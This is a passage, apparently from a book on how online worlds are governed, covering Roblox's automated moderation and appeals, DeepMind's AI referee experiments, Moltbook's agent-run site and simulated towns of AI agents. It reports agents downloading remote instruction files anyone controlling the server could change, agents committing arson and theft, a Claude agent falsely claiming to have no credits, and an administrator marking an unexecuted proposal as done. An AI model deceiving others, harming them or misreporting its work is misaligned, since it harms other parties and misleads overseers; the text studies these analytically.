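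But players could accept a Tribunal verdict partly because other players had read the case and were free to let the accused go. Even a correct prediction of the verdict lacks that, and predictions are least reliable in close cases, where people most want a real hearing. A model that predicts verdicts also reproduces the jury's faults. Jurors were volunteers who saw only accused players and at first earned money for agreeing with each other. One wrote on the forum about how good it felt to "click that PUNISH key". Standards also differed between regions, and Blackburn and Kwak's North American model predicted Western European verdicts less well than American ones.

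Verdicts also go out of date. Suppose 70 percent of jurors in 2013 would have punished a certain phrase, but it has since become a harmless joke and only 40 percent would punish it now. A jury would start pardoning people who used it, while a model trained on the 2013 votes would keep punishing them, and no one could detect the problem from those votes alone.

Riot can retrain its models, but without juries it has worse training data. It still receives reports, but these are accusations from people who were in the match and often lost it. Blackburn and Kwak saw the second stage, in which uninvolved players judged the case, as a way to remove this bias. Players have no button for saying that a report was unfair. If Riot trained the software on penalties it had already issued, the software would mostly learn to repeat its earlier decisions. Staff can reverse mistaken penalties, as European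 law expects of many platforms, and could label new examples. That would keep the models current, but the company would then be setting the standards.

New verdicts from players matter more in League of Legends than in Counter-Strike. Investigators can sometimes establish in other ways whether somebody used a cheat, but whether "gg noobs" deserves a penalty depends on what players think of it, and Riot set up the Tribunal to find out.

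None of this justifies bringing back the old Tribunal. It left victims exposed to abusive players for weeks, and it relied on unpaid volunteers to read abuse, which Sparrow reasonably called "not exactly an ethical business model". A much smaller jury could check the software instead. If jurors agreed with the software about 80 percent of the time, about 1,500 randomly chosen cases a month would be enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. With 100 jurors per case, they would cast 150,000 votes a month, about 4 percent of the Tribunal's monthly average in its first year, when players cast 47 million votes. Someone outside Riot should draw the sample, and it should include matches that nobody reported, so that jurors don't see only accused players. Riot could publish the cases without names, which would give players a body of precedent again. At fifty cents a vote, the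 jurors would cost $75,000 a month, and this time Riot should pay them whether or not they agree with the majority.

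## How Roblox moderates a world of children largely by machine

Software on Roblox reads every message before anyone else sees it, whereas the software in League of Legends reads a chat log after a player complains. Most of the people Roblox's software judges are children. Roblox is a platform where users build games for each other, from simple obstacle courses to whole towns, and pay for things inside them with a currency called Robux. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*, put its average at 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, 15 million more than in the previous quarter but 14 million fewer than a year earlier.

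For years Roblox relied on the ages people typed in when they signed up. Since January 2026 it has required anyone who wants to chat to take an age check, and the results showed a younger population than the self-reported ages had. According to Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), 35 percent of the daily users who had taken the check by the end of January were under 13, 38 percent were between 13 and 17, and 27 percent were adults. Fewer than half of daily users had taken it by then. The true share of young children is probably higher, because chat is off by default for children under nine, which gives them less reason to take the check.

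### What the machines decide

In early 2025, Roblox users sent 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or about 62 each. Roblox (2025) estimated that checking them by hand would take hundreds of thousands of moderators working around the clock. Its filters check each message within milliseconds and replace anything forbidden with hash marks. Separate models detect different offenses. One detects personal information, since a stranger who asks a child for a phone number may be planning to harm the child, and it handles up to 370,000 messages a second. In a 2026 letter to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, Roblox said that it also rephrases messages containing profanity. This spares children the swearing, but other players then read words the sender didn't type.

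Software can't block speech in the same way, because people hear it as it is spoken. Roblox transcribes voice chat, and a model classifies the transcript within 15 seconds. The speaker first gets a warning on the screen and can later lose access to voice chat. In 2025 the system covered eight languages, although users were communicating in 28. Roblox reported a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If that means 1 percent of innocent clips, the software would wrongly flag up to 83 clips a second at the peak load of 8,300. A mistaken warning does little harm, but penalties grow with each further violation.

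When a creator uploads a three-dimensional item, software photographs it from several angles and a vision model examines the pictures. When a creator publishes a game, other models search it for forbidden language and tricks for evading the safety systems, and human reviewers look at whatever the models flag. People also handle user reports that need judgment, complex investigations and random quality checks. Roblox says it trains its models to remove too much rather than too little. That is reasonable where children are concerned, but it makes a good appeals system more important.

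The Digital Services Act requires Roblox to publish moderation figures for the European Union. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists 2,563,531 measures that Roblox took on its own initiative, meaning removals, suspensions and terminations that didn't start with a user's report. Software took 71 percent of them without human involvement.

One of the report's tables looks wrong. In all 13 categories of violation, the number of cases that software alone detected exactly equals the number of items Roblox removed. Taken literally, the table means that software found everything Roblox removed and nothing that led it to suspend or terminate an account. That is hard to believe, because Roblox's voice software can lead to a suspension in real time. The table is therefore poor evidence of how many bans begin with automated detection.

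### What the filter misses

Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues tested the chat filter from outside the company in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026). Because Roblox gives researchers no way to download chat, the team recorded the screen in four popular games during 2024 and 2025, then used text-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users.

The filter had masked part of 88,273 of those messages, or 4.3 percent. Roblox had reported finding violations in as little as 0.01 percent of what users uploaded in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Roblox was counting about a trillion items of every kind and may not treat a masked word as a violation. But anyone who saw only the company's figure would greatly underestimate how often its software intervenes. If the four games were typical, the filter would mask something in more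 than 260 million messages a day. The 2.6 million measures in the EU report therefore can't include masking, the decision Roblox's software makes most often.

To find what the filter had missed, the researchers divided the messages into 38,856 blocks of about 50 and used a language model to screen them. The model flagged 7,254 blocks, nearly one in five. The researchers then read flagged conversations until they stopped finding new kinds of problem. They found grooming, sexual remarks about minors, bullying, talk of self-harm and requests for personal information. They did not check every flagged block, so one in five can't be taken as the filter's failure rate. The study shows that the filter handles single words much better than conversations that gradually turn dangerous.

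Kaushik and Hasan also followed 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. These users split words across several lines, swapped letters for numbers, invented code words and tried different spellings to see which would get through. Because the filter responds instantly to every attempt, they can quickly learn what works. Roblox retrains its models as slang changes, so users have to keep experimenting.

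### Rules written for posts

Roblox's written rules largely resemble those of social media companies. In the November 2026 comparison of community guidelines, Ananny found that immersive platforms' rules resemble the early rules of social media, with some additions for harms that involve avatars' bodies. Roblox's 2025 standards fit this description. Most of their 20 topics, such as terrorism, hate speech, self-injury and spam, could appear in the rules of any social network. Only a few, such as cheating and the Roblox economy, plainly belong to a game. The similarity doesn't prove that Roblox copied anyone, since these companies are subject to many of the same laws.

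Rules of this kind work well for posts because a moderator can judge each post separately. In a virtual world, harmless objects can be combined into something vile. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, told Fox News that the company already moderated every object but that "how they come together and interact has long been a challenge."

Roblox uses a system that judges chat, avatars' behavior and their surroundings together. Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026) reported in March that the system was shutting down about 5,000 servers a day. A server is one running copy of a game, and in the games that Kaushik and Hasan recorded, server limits ranged from 15 to 48 players. Shutting down a server stops the abuse at once but also ejects everyone on it. If the average server held ten people, 50,000 people a day would be ejected, many of them because of something another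 player did. This penalty is milder than a ban because they can usually join another copy, but it falls on people who haven't been accused of anything.

### Who may talk to whom

The age check makes some offenses impossible instead of trying to catch them, much as Bartle described an operator preventing theft by rewriting the code. Roblox began requiring the check in December 2025 in countries including Australia and New Zealand, and extended it in January 2026 to every region with chat. Users can show an identity document or let Persona's software estimate their age from a video of their face. Those who refuse can't communicate at all and, according to S&P Global, can reach only content meant for the youngest children.

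Roblox then uses the result to limit which strangers a person can chat with inside a game:

| Age | Strangers they may chat with | Voice chat in games |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Under 13, if a parent turns chat on | No |
| 9–12 | Under 16 | No |
| 13–15 | 9 to 17 | Yes |
| 16–17 | 13 to 24 | Yes |
| 18 and over | 16 and over | Yes |

When two rows set different limits, the stricter one presumably applies, so a 30-year-old can't approach a 16-year-old but a 24-year-old can. The limits don't apply to people a user has accepted as "trusted friends".

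In independent tests, the age estimates for people under 18 were wrong by 1.4 years on average. Three of the age bands are only two to four years wide, so the software will put many children near a boundary in the wrong band. If it mistakes a 15-year-old for a 16-year-old, 24-year-old strangers can talk to her. Mistaking an adult for a child is more dangerous, and the 1.4-year average doesn't measure how often that happens because it covers only minors. Adults can also use a child's account. Roblox says it looks for behavior that doesn't fit a user's recorded age and may then ask for another check. Adults may redo a mistaken check once, and parents may correct a child's age once.

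Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reports that 64 percent of daily users had completed a check by the end of September 2026. That left about 50 million people a day who could play but not chat. Mobilegamer.biz also reported that safety and moderation tools had damaged engagement, though the comparison was with a year in which two Roblox games had been enormous hits. A company that loses business by protecting children will be tempted to loosen the protections later.

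### Three million appeals

When Roblox removes something or penalizes an account, it notifies the user and offers an appeal. Users in the EU made 3,130,004 appeals in 2025:

| Decision | Appeals | Reversed in full or in part | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing content | 374,241 | 120,673 | 32.2% |
| Suspending or terminating an account | 2,755,763 | 295,630 | 10.7% |
| All | 3,130,004 | 416,303 | 13.3% |

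The European Commission reports that platforms overall have reversed 30 percent of appealed decisions. Roblox's lower share could mean that its bans are more accurate or that its reviewers are harder to persuade. It still reversed about 810 account penalties a day in the EU alone. Some of these reversals probably reflected leniency rather than error, because Roblox also considers how serious the violation was and how the user has behaved.

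The figures can't be used to calculate what proportion of punished users appeal. Roblox lists 599,248 suspensions and terminations that it imposed on its own initiative, but it received more than four times as many appeals against account penalties. The most likely explanation is that the list leaves out most penalties because they followed reports from other users. Some people may also have appealed more than once.

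Roblox says it uses people for appeals, and European law forbids leaving them to software alone. Half of the decisions took less than an hour, which doesn't prove that software made them. The EU's share comes to about 8,600 appeals a day, which 36 people working eight-hour shifts could decide if each appeal took two minutes. But two minutes is not long to work out what a 12-year-old meant by a joke, and Roblox doesn't publish how long its reviewers spend.

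Users whose appeals Roblox rejects can complain to an independent body certified by regulators. Only 247 complaints reached Roblox this way in 2025, about one for every 11,000 appeals it had rejected. The median case took 43 days. The bodies issued 89 rulings, 27 of them wholly or partly against Roblox. The company reported implementing 51.9 percent of outcomes but didn't give the underlying numbers; 14 out of 27 would round to that percentage. If those are the numbers, Roblox left 13 of the 27 rulings against it unimplemented, as the law allows. The process also helped some users without a ruling, because Roblox reversed its decision before the body had finished.

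### When a ban takes someone's income

Song, Hernandez and colleagues report in *Digital Risks and Coping Practices among Roblox Game Creators* that Roblox creators earned almost $598 million in the first half of 2025. Creators need at least 30,000 Robux, worth about $105, before they can exchange them for real money. Until then, Roblox holds their earnings as well as their games, so a ban can cut them off from both.

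Song and colleagues interviewed 20 creators in early 2024, seven of whom made games full time. The creators described moderation as unpredictable and appeals as slow, automated or unanswered, and some censored their own work to stay safe. Interviews with 20 volunteers can't show how often Roblox makes mistakes, and its systems have changed since then. But creators still make the same complaints on Roblox's developer forum.

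The forum posts are one-sided, but they describe problems that wouldn't show up in a count of reversals. In *Creator group and UGC assets were not fully restored*, a creator reported winning an appeal in July 2026 and getting their account back, but the group they sold items through stayed blocked and some of the items were still missing. In Roblox's statistics, an appeal like that would count as a success. In *Wrongful Auto-moderation Support*, a new developer described losing an account and about 25,000 Robux, which cost roughly $250, just as they published a game. The stated reason was a Twitter handle that the developer denied ever having. An automated process later reopened the account.

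Other users described failures of the appeals system. In *Roblox ai moderation terminated accounts*, a user lost access in August 2025 because Roblox had linked the account to somebody else's serious violation. Roblox refused to review the penalty because it was more than 30 days old, apparently counting from a record dated July 2024, when the account still worked. In *My Roblox Account Was Terminated*, a young creator reported losing an account over an item that someone else had made. A third thread, *Experience moderated for “Sexual Content”, no escalation path after appeals are exhausted*, asked Roblox to show creators which part of a game had broken the rules. Creators need that information to fix the game or to explain why the software misjudged it.

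### Lawsuits and settlements

While creators complained that Roblox removed too much, US states accused it of not doing enough to protect children. In the summer of 2025, Louisiana alleged that the platform lacked safety protocols, which Roblox vehemently denied, according to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*. Texas and Kentucky also sued. Arkansas sued both Roblox and the chat service Discord in June 2026, according to Vrbin's *Arkansas sues Roblox and Discord, accusing platforms of putting children at risk* (2026). Both companies disputed the allegations. In August 2026, Ohio sued on behalf of state pension funds, arguing that Roblox had misled investors about child safety and cost the funds $21.5 million, according to Scripps News' *Ohio sues gaming giant Roblox on behalf of pensioners who've lost $21.5M* (2026).

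Families of children whom predators met on Roblox have also sued. Like Marc Bragg, they have first had to fight over arbitration. AboutLawsuits.com's *Roblox Lawsuit* (2026), a marketing page that recruits plaintiffs, reports that US senators have opposed Roblox's arbitration clause in one family's appeal.

Roblox has settled with two states. It agreed to pay Mississippi $14 million, $9 million of which will fund digital literacy lessons, according to KFBK News Radio's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026). It will pay Kansas $10 million and must "implement or continue" measures including age verification, chat restrictions and limits on transferring Robux, according to KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M*.

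As the word "continue" implies, Roblox had already introduced some of these measures, and it is hard to say what first prompted them. heise's *Roblox Success* described the age check as a response to a US lawsuit. In its letter to Ofcom, Roblox insisted that British law didn't require this kind of check and called its cooperation voluntary. But Roblox had a legal reason to avoid admitting a duty, and it introduced the check only months after Louisiana's accusations, so the lawsuits probably hastened it. Whatever Roblox's original motive, Kansas can now hold it to the agreement, whereas Jagex could drop its promise about the voting threshold because nobody outside the company could enforce it.

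The effect of publicity is harder to isolate, since each lawsuit also made headlines. In August 2025, Roblox banned a YouTuber known as Schlep, who had posed as a child to expose predators and said his work had led to six arrests. Roblox argued that such vigilantes broke its safety rules and should report suspects instead of luring them. That argument had some merit, because a system that looks for adults pretending to be children can't easily exempt the well-meaning ones. But Roblox was punishing someone who had embarrassed it by finding what its own checks had missed, as CCP did when it banned Kugutsumen's accounts. The dispute drew attention to Roblox's failures just as states were beginning to sue.

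Appeals have had a narrower effect. They have restored accounts and items, and Roblox adds overturned decisions to its models' training data. This may prevent similar mistakes, but Roblox doesn't credit appeals with any change to its rules. Governments can also block Roblox entirely. Russia did so in December 2025, according to SQ Magazine, and its players lost the platform and whatever they had built there.

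Officials are still trying to get basic information. The Arizona Attorney General's Office has asked a court to make Roblox comply with its investigation. In August 2026, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) asked how many reports of sexual exploitation of minors Roblox had received in each of the previous three years, and how many children's accounts had parental controls beyond the defaults. The EU report isn't enough to answer the first question. Its "protection of minors" category contains 77,011 notices of illegal content from users but only 3,417 measures that Roblox took on its own initiative. Roblox's systems may have missed most of what users reported, or Roblox may have filed similar cases under other headings. Only someone with access to the cases could tell which.

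## What happened when AI systems were given rules to set or enforce

People at Roblox write the rules that its software enforces. In experiments at Google DeepMind, an AI system made the rule for dividing money among human players, who then voted on the result. The owner of Moltbook, the message board for AI agents, reportedly left his own agent to run a public website, though outsiders know much less about what that agent did.

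### Dividing the fund

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had people play an investment game in groups of four. In every round, one "head" player received 10 coins, and three "tail" players each received between 2 and 10, depending on the group. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

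The researchers tested three traditional rules for dividing the shared fund. Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone receives the same amount. Under the libertarian rule, each player receives 1.6 times what they put in. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, payment depends on the fraction of their own coins that players contributed, so a poor player who gives everything earns more than a rich one who gives half.

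Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund holds 17 coins, which grow to 27.2.

| Rule | Paid to each tail player | Paid to head player | Head player's total, with coins kept | Head player's total after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
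| Liberal egalitarian | 7.8 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the head player a reason to contribute here, but it does not reduce the group's initial inequality. Real players' behavior roughly matched the table. Over ten rounds, contributions fell under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players learned to contribute more, but the head player did not.

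DeepMind wanted a rule that people would like better than any of these. Training a system on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers worked in stages:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games.
2. They gave these simulated players a way of voting. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended mostly on their payout relative to their starting coins, so a simulated player tended to favor whichever rule paid it more by that measure.
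3. They trained the AI referee by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by trial and error towards a higher score. The score was the number of simulated votes it won against a rival rule.
4. They tested the referee on new people and used the results to improve the simulated players.

The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarian, but it also gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

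People in groups of four played ten rounds under each of two referees, then voted on which to have for a final, paid game. If three of the four chose the same referee, the group had a 75 percent chance of getting it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Voters | Share preferring the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
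| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| An AI trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The human referees were former players who earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave tail players too little credit for contributing a lot from a small income. Koster and colleagues called them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fairness. That is generous, since the referees had trained for only about an hour and a professional economist might have done better. Voters were also judging their payouts without knowing which referees were human, and some might have voted differently if they had known that a machine was dividing the money.

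### Voting without a say in the goal

The players voted with money at stake, after trying both options. Few operators have offered their users such a vote. But the researchers had decided everything that came before it, including the system's goal and the rules it would compete against. Players could not propose a rule of their own, ask why they had received 3.9 coins, or challenge the amount. They also could not reject both options, whereas Old School RuneScape's players can reject a change and keep the game they have.

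A majority can also approve a rule that treats a minority badly, and the three tail players could always outvote the head player. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggested adding protections for minorities to the system's goal. Somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how much, and the players had no part in such decisions.

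In the experiment, the head player's best protection was the power to stop contributing. The AI trained on self-interested simulated players learned to pay mostly the tail players, who had three of the four votes. Real head players then withheld their coins, which left everyone poorer, and the rule lost the vote. Like the power of exit, withholding protects a minority only if it has something the others need.

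Koster and colleagues wrote that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'". They presented the method as a way to design policies, with elected representatives deciding whether to adopt them. The study therefore tested the quality of a rule and left open how people could hold its maker to account.

### The flower field

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a different game and a different goal. A "manager" controlled a field of up to 200 flowers. In each round it gave flowers to four players, who kept some and returned the rest. The number returned was multiplied by 1.4, and an empty field never recovered. The AI manager's goal was to maximize the total that players kept over 40 rounds, regardless of what they thought of it.

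If the manager hands out the whole field, players can keep about 29 percent of it (0.4/1.4) without shrinking it. If they all keep half, the field loses 30 percent of its flowers every round and has fewer than six left after ten rounds.

The researchers compared the AI with managers that gave equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, or a mixture of the two. Forty groups played under each manager. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone ends up with the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

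| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares let players take without giving, and the field usually collapsed. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing even once was shut out permanently, because they received no flowers and so had none to return in later rounds. The AI manager also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the field was low and shared more equally when it was full. Players kept about 150 percent more in total under the AI manager than under proportional shares.

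The AI's policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares depends on how full the field is:

*w = (flowers in the field / 200)²²*

With 200 flowers, *w* is 1 and each player gets 50. With 180, *w* is about 0.1, so a player who returned nothing in the last round gets between four and five flowers. With 150, that player gets almost none.

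In a second experiment, this simple rule did as well as the AI and produced less inequality. The researchers then retrained the AI on more data, and the new version earned players more in total than the simple rule. But in a questionnaire, players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer and easier to understand and saying they would rather play under it again.

The preference for the simple rule has at least two possible explanations besides the rule itself. The rule produced more equal results, and the researchers had told its players how it worked. Players under the AI read only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible, a message the study describes as "intentionally less informative". People may therefore have been rating the explanation as much as the manager. A fairer test would have given some groups the simple rule without explaining it.

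Either way, players preferred a different manager from the one that best achieved the researchers' goal, and nothing in the game let them act on that preference. In the 2022 study, an unpopular referee lost votes, so training would have favored a more popular one. In the 2025 study, the system's score counted only the flowers people kept, so it could have continued to score well even if players disliked it. An operator could make the same mistake by training an AI administrator to maximize spending or hours of play and treating a high score as evidence that players consent to how it governs.

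*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the same researchers, gives examples of other goals. One earlier project trained a simulated tax authority to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. That formula treats a 10 percent rise in either one as equally valuable, a political judgment that voters disagree about. The simulated taxpayers learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax. The review warns that opaque systems that shape how people deal with each other may have harmful side effects.

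Participants in both sets of experiments were from the UK and the US and played with strangers for about half an hour. None of them had friends or a house in the game, so they had much less to lose from a bad ruler than a resident of Second Life does.

### Moltbook's agent in charge

Moltbook is a messier case because it was open to the public and nobody designed it as an experiment. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, told the New York Times, according to Engadget, that he wanted to give his agent, Clawd Clawderberg, a purpose beyond managing to-do lists and answering emails. The Week's *Moltbook*, citing NBC News, reported that he had "largely handed the reins" to the agent. It reportedly posted announcements, removed spam and banned abusers.

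No public record seems to exist of which posts the agent deleted, whom it banned, why, or how often Schlicht overruled it, so it is unclear how much it moderated or how well. But Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found a lot of spam and coordinated manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters within days of the launch, so the agent was not keeping up.

Several other claims from those weeks don't hold up when checked. Much of this table draws on *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the cloud security company Wiz reports what it found in the site's database.

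| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million agents had joined | About 17,000 people owned them all, an average of 88 each |
| Only AI agents could post | A person could post as an agent with a simple command, and the site couldn't tell |
| An AI built the site | Schlicht said he wrote no code, but had "a vision for the technical architecture" |
| Agents were plotting to talk in private | Several of the viral posts about this seem to have been promoting commercial services |

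AI agents did write some of the posts. Platformer reported that when the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, it wrote posts much like the others. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Fortune that the content was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics people had chosen.

### Rules that agents download

Moltbook's most unusual feature was the way it instructed its users. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI agent work continuously on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes what happened when an owner connected one to Moltbook. The agent installed a file that told it to return to Moltbook's server every 30 minutes, download a second file of instructions and carry them out step by step. These told it to check the feed and perhaps to comment or post. (*From Agent-Only Social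 Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) gives the interval as roughly four hours.)

A games company can ban players but can't normally decide what they do next. Whoever controlled Moltbook's instruction file could propose an action to every connected agent within hours. Owners could disconnect their agents, but they would first have had to notice a change to the file.

A third file, containing rules, appeared only after the site opened. It limited how often agents could post and restricted what new agents could do in the site's communities. It is unclear whether Schlicht or his agent wrote it. The limits were overdue, since Wiz had found that anyone could register millions of agents with a short program.

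Some agents also seem to have policed each other. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports "selective social regulation" in a community without human moderators. But an agent that scolds another for a risky post might be following its owner's prompt, or might actually be a person.

### Three hours on a Saturday night

On January 31, 2026, Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook's website sent to every visitor. Such keys can be safe to publish if the database restricts what each visitor may see and change, but Moltbook's database did not. Anyone could read roughly 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and the secret tokens that controlled 1.5 million accounts. A stranger with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that it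 let anyone take control of the site's agents.

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC. The Moltbook team secured the database tables of agents, owners and site administrators at 23:29, and those of private messages and votes at 00:13. Outsiders could still edit posts, which Wiz proved by rewriting one. The team blocked that at 00:44 and secured the last exposed tables at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message. Wiz credits the team with making the repairs with Wiz's help. It doesn't mention Schlicht's agent, and it is unclear whether the agent wrote any of the fixes.

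The flaw made fair moderation impossible while it lasted. If the agent had banned an account for spreading spam, the owner could have replied that somebody else had used the account's token, and nobody could have ruled that out. Anyone could also have altered the posts that served as evidence. An AI administrator may apply a rule perfectly and still punish the wrong party if its records are unreliable.

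An outsider, Wiz, found the security problem at Moltbook, as Kugutsumen had found a problem at EVE Online, but Moltbook's team thanked Wiz instead of banning it. That was a good response to a security report, though it gave the owners of banned agents no way to appeal. Wiz had not looked at whether the site's moderation was fair.

In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were joining Meta's AI research unit. In its statement, Meta praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents but did not mention an AI running the site. *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* (Curry, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Meta would keep the site open. Moltbook's owners could sell it without asking the agent or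 anyone who used the site, whatever the agent had been deciding from day to day.

### DeepMind's plan for EVE

DeepMind is taking a more cautious approach in EVE Online, a much older virtual society. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 21, 2026) describes DeepMind's research partnership with Fenris Creations, the company formerly called CCP. DeepMind wants to study whether AI agents can keep learning, remember events over long periods, plan months or years ahead, and deal with many others who cooperate, compete and negotiate.

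The research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a newer game in the same universe with programmable structures and rules that can change. DeepMind wants to study there how people and agents can coexist, and would consider bringing the agents into EVE Online itself, or the shooter EVE Vanguard, "only when capabilities are mature". Players already have access to a simpler form of DeepMind's technology, a guidance system that uses its Gemini model to help newcomers with answers drawn from real questions and replies in the game's help channel.

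Under the plan, the agents would mostly be participants, such as companions for players or computer-run characters that adapt to events. DeepMind also suggests using them to test games before release. The plan does not propose that agents write EVE's rules, moderate its chat, judge cheating or decide who gets banned. A character that adapts could still take over a little of an administrator's third job, deciding how the world responds, if for example it chose what to charge each customer. Fenris would need to decide whether a player who thinks such a character cheated them can complain, and to whom.

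Starting offline is sensible, because no player can lose a ship to a mistake there. But an offline copy has no players in it, so it can't show whether they would accept a bad decision. Frontier's players will be the first who can object. The plan doesn't say whether they can refuse to take part, what would count as "mature", or who would judge it. It also gives no role to EVE's elected council, which would be an obvious body to consult before agents enter the live game. Hilmar Pétursson, who still runs the company, said the work would help people understand how humans and AI can coexist "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life". But EVE's players have spent two decades building alliances and fortunes there, and they will face the question of who may overrule an agent as soon as one arrives.

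## What simulated towns of AI agents show about honest and dishonest hosts

DeepMind's research in EVE begins in a copy of the game that has no players. In 2026 two other groups built towns inhabited only by AI agents, where they could leave the law unenforced or install a corrupt host without hurting anyone. Emergence AI's towns showed how differently agents behave when nobody enforces the laws. Researchers at CoordX then rebuilt the town to compare ways of enforcing the laws, and found that a central host protected the residents only while it was honest.

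### Five towns with the same laws

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, built for ten agents. It had more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Each agent had a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and more than 120 tools for moving, talking, voting and publishing. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. To recharge, they needed credits, which they earned mainly by presenting their achievements to the other agents and winning votes.

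Emergence AI ran five towns for 15 days each. Four each used a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four. The towns started with the same roles, resources and constitution, which residents could amend if 70 percent agreed. The agents' instructions described punching, stealing and arson as crimes, but agents had working tools for all three. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but nothing happened when they did, because Emergence AI wanted to see whether agents would follow rules without enforcement.

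| Town | Crimes | Survivors | Proposals | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | 2 | No votes cast |
| All four models | 352 | 3 | 59 | 63% |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and most of the voting figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Gizmodo treated the voting percentages as the share of proposals that passed, but Akkil and colleagues define them as the share of individual votes cast in favor.

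Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported Grok's crimes and its extinction together, but the crimes probably did not cause the extinction. Grok's town and Gemini's both had about 46 crimes a day, and no agents died in Gemini's. The CoordX researchers concluded from the logs that Grok's agents had apparently died from lack of energy, some of them while they still had credits to recharge. GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes and died because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

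Claude's town had the highest count of proven deceptions, even though it looks ideal in the table. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against their credit records and confirmed 18 messages in which a Claude agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, when it still had some. The count greatly exaggerates how often this happened, since the same plea sent to five neighbors counted five times. They estimate that the town's 29 flagged deceptions, including 11 from experiments the agents had declared, amount to about six episodes.

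The 98 percent approval is also less remarkable than it looks. A proposal passed automatically once six residents besides its author supported it, and Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of about 5.7 per proposal. If voting stopped at that point, up to three opponents of each law may never have had a chance to vote.

Agents also behaved differently when the town included other models. A Claude agent called Kade broke no rules in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade responded with one threat and two thefts. Grok's agents broke fewer rules in the mixed town, with violations in 0.4 percent of their actions, compared with 4.6 percent among themselves. Akkil and colleagues argue that testing a model alone can't establish how it will behave in a society. That is plausible, but three offenses by one agent are weak evidence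 that good models learn bad habits.

Each town also had a limited AI administrator, an unseen system that checked proposals for clarity and carried out those that passed, which could include amending the constitution or removing an agent. Like LambdaMOO's wizards, it was supposed to do only what residents had chosen. In the mixed town, residents proposed creating a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared, and the survivors spent several days preparing a welcome. Akkil and colleagues later counted a claim about Lux as misinformation, although the town hall's record may have misled the agent that made it.

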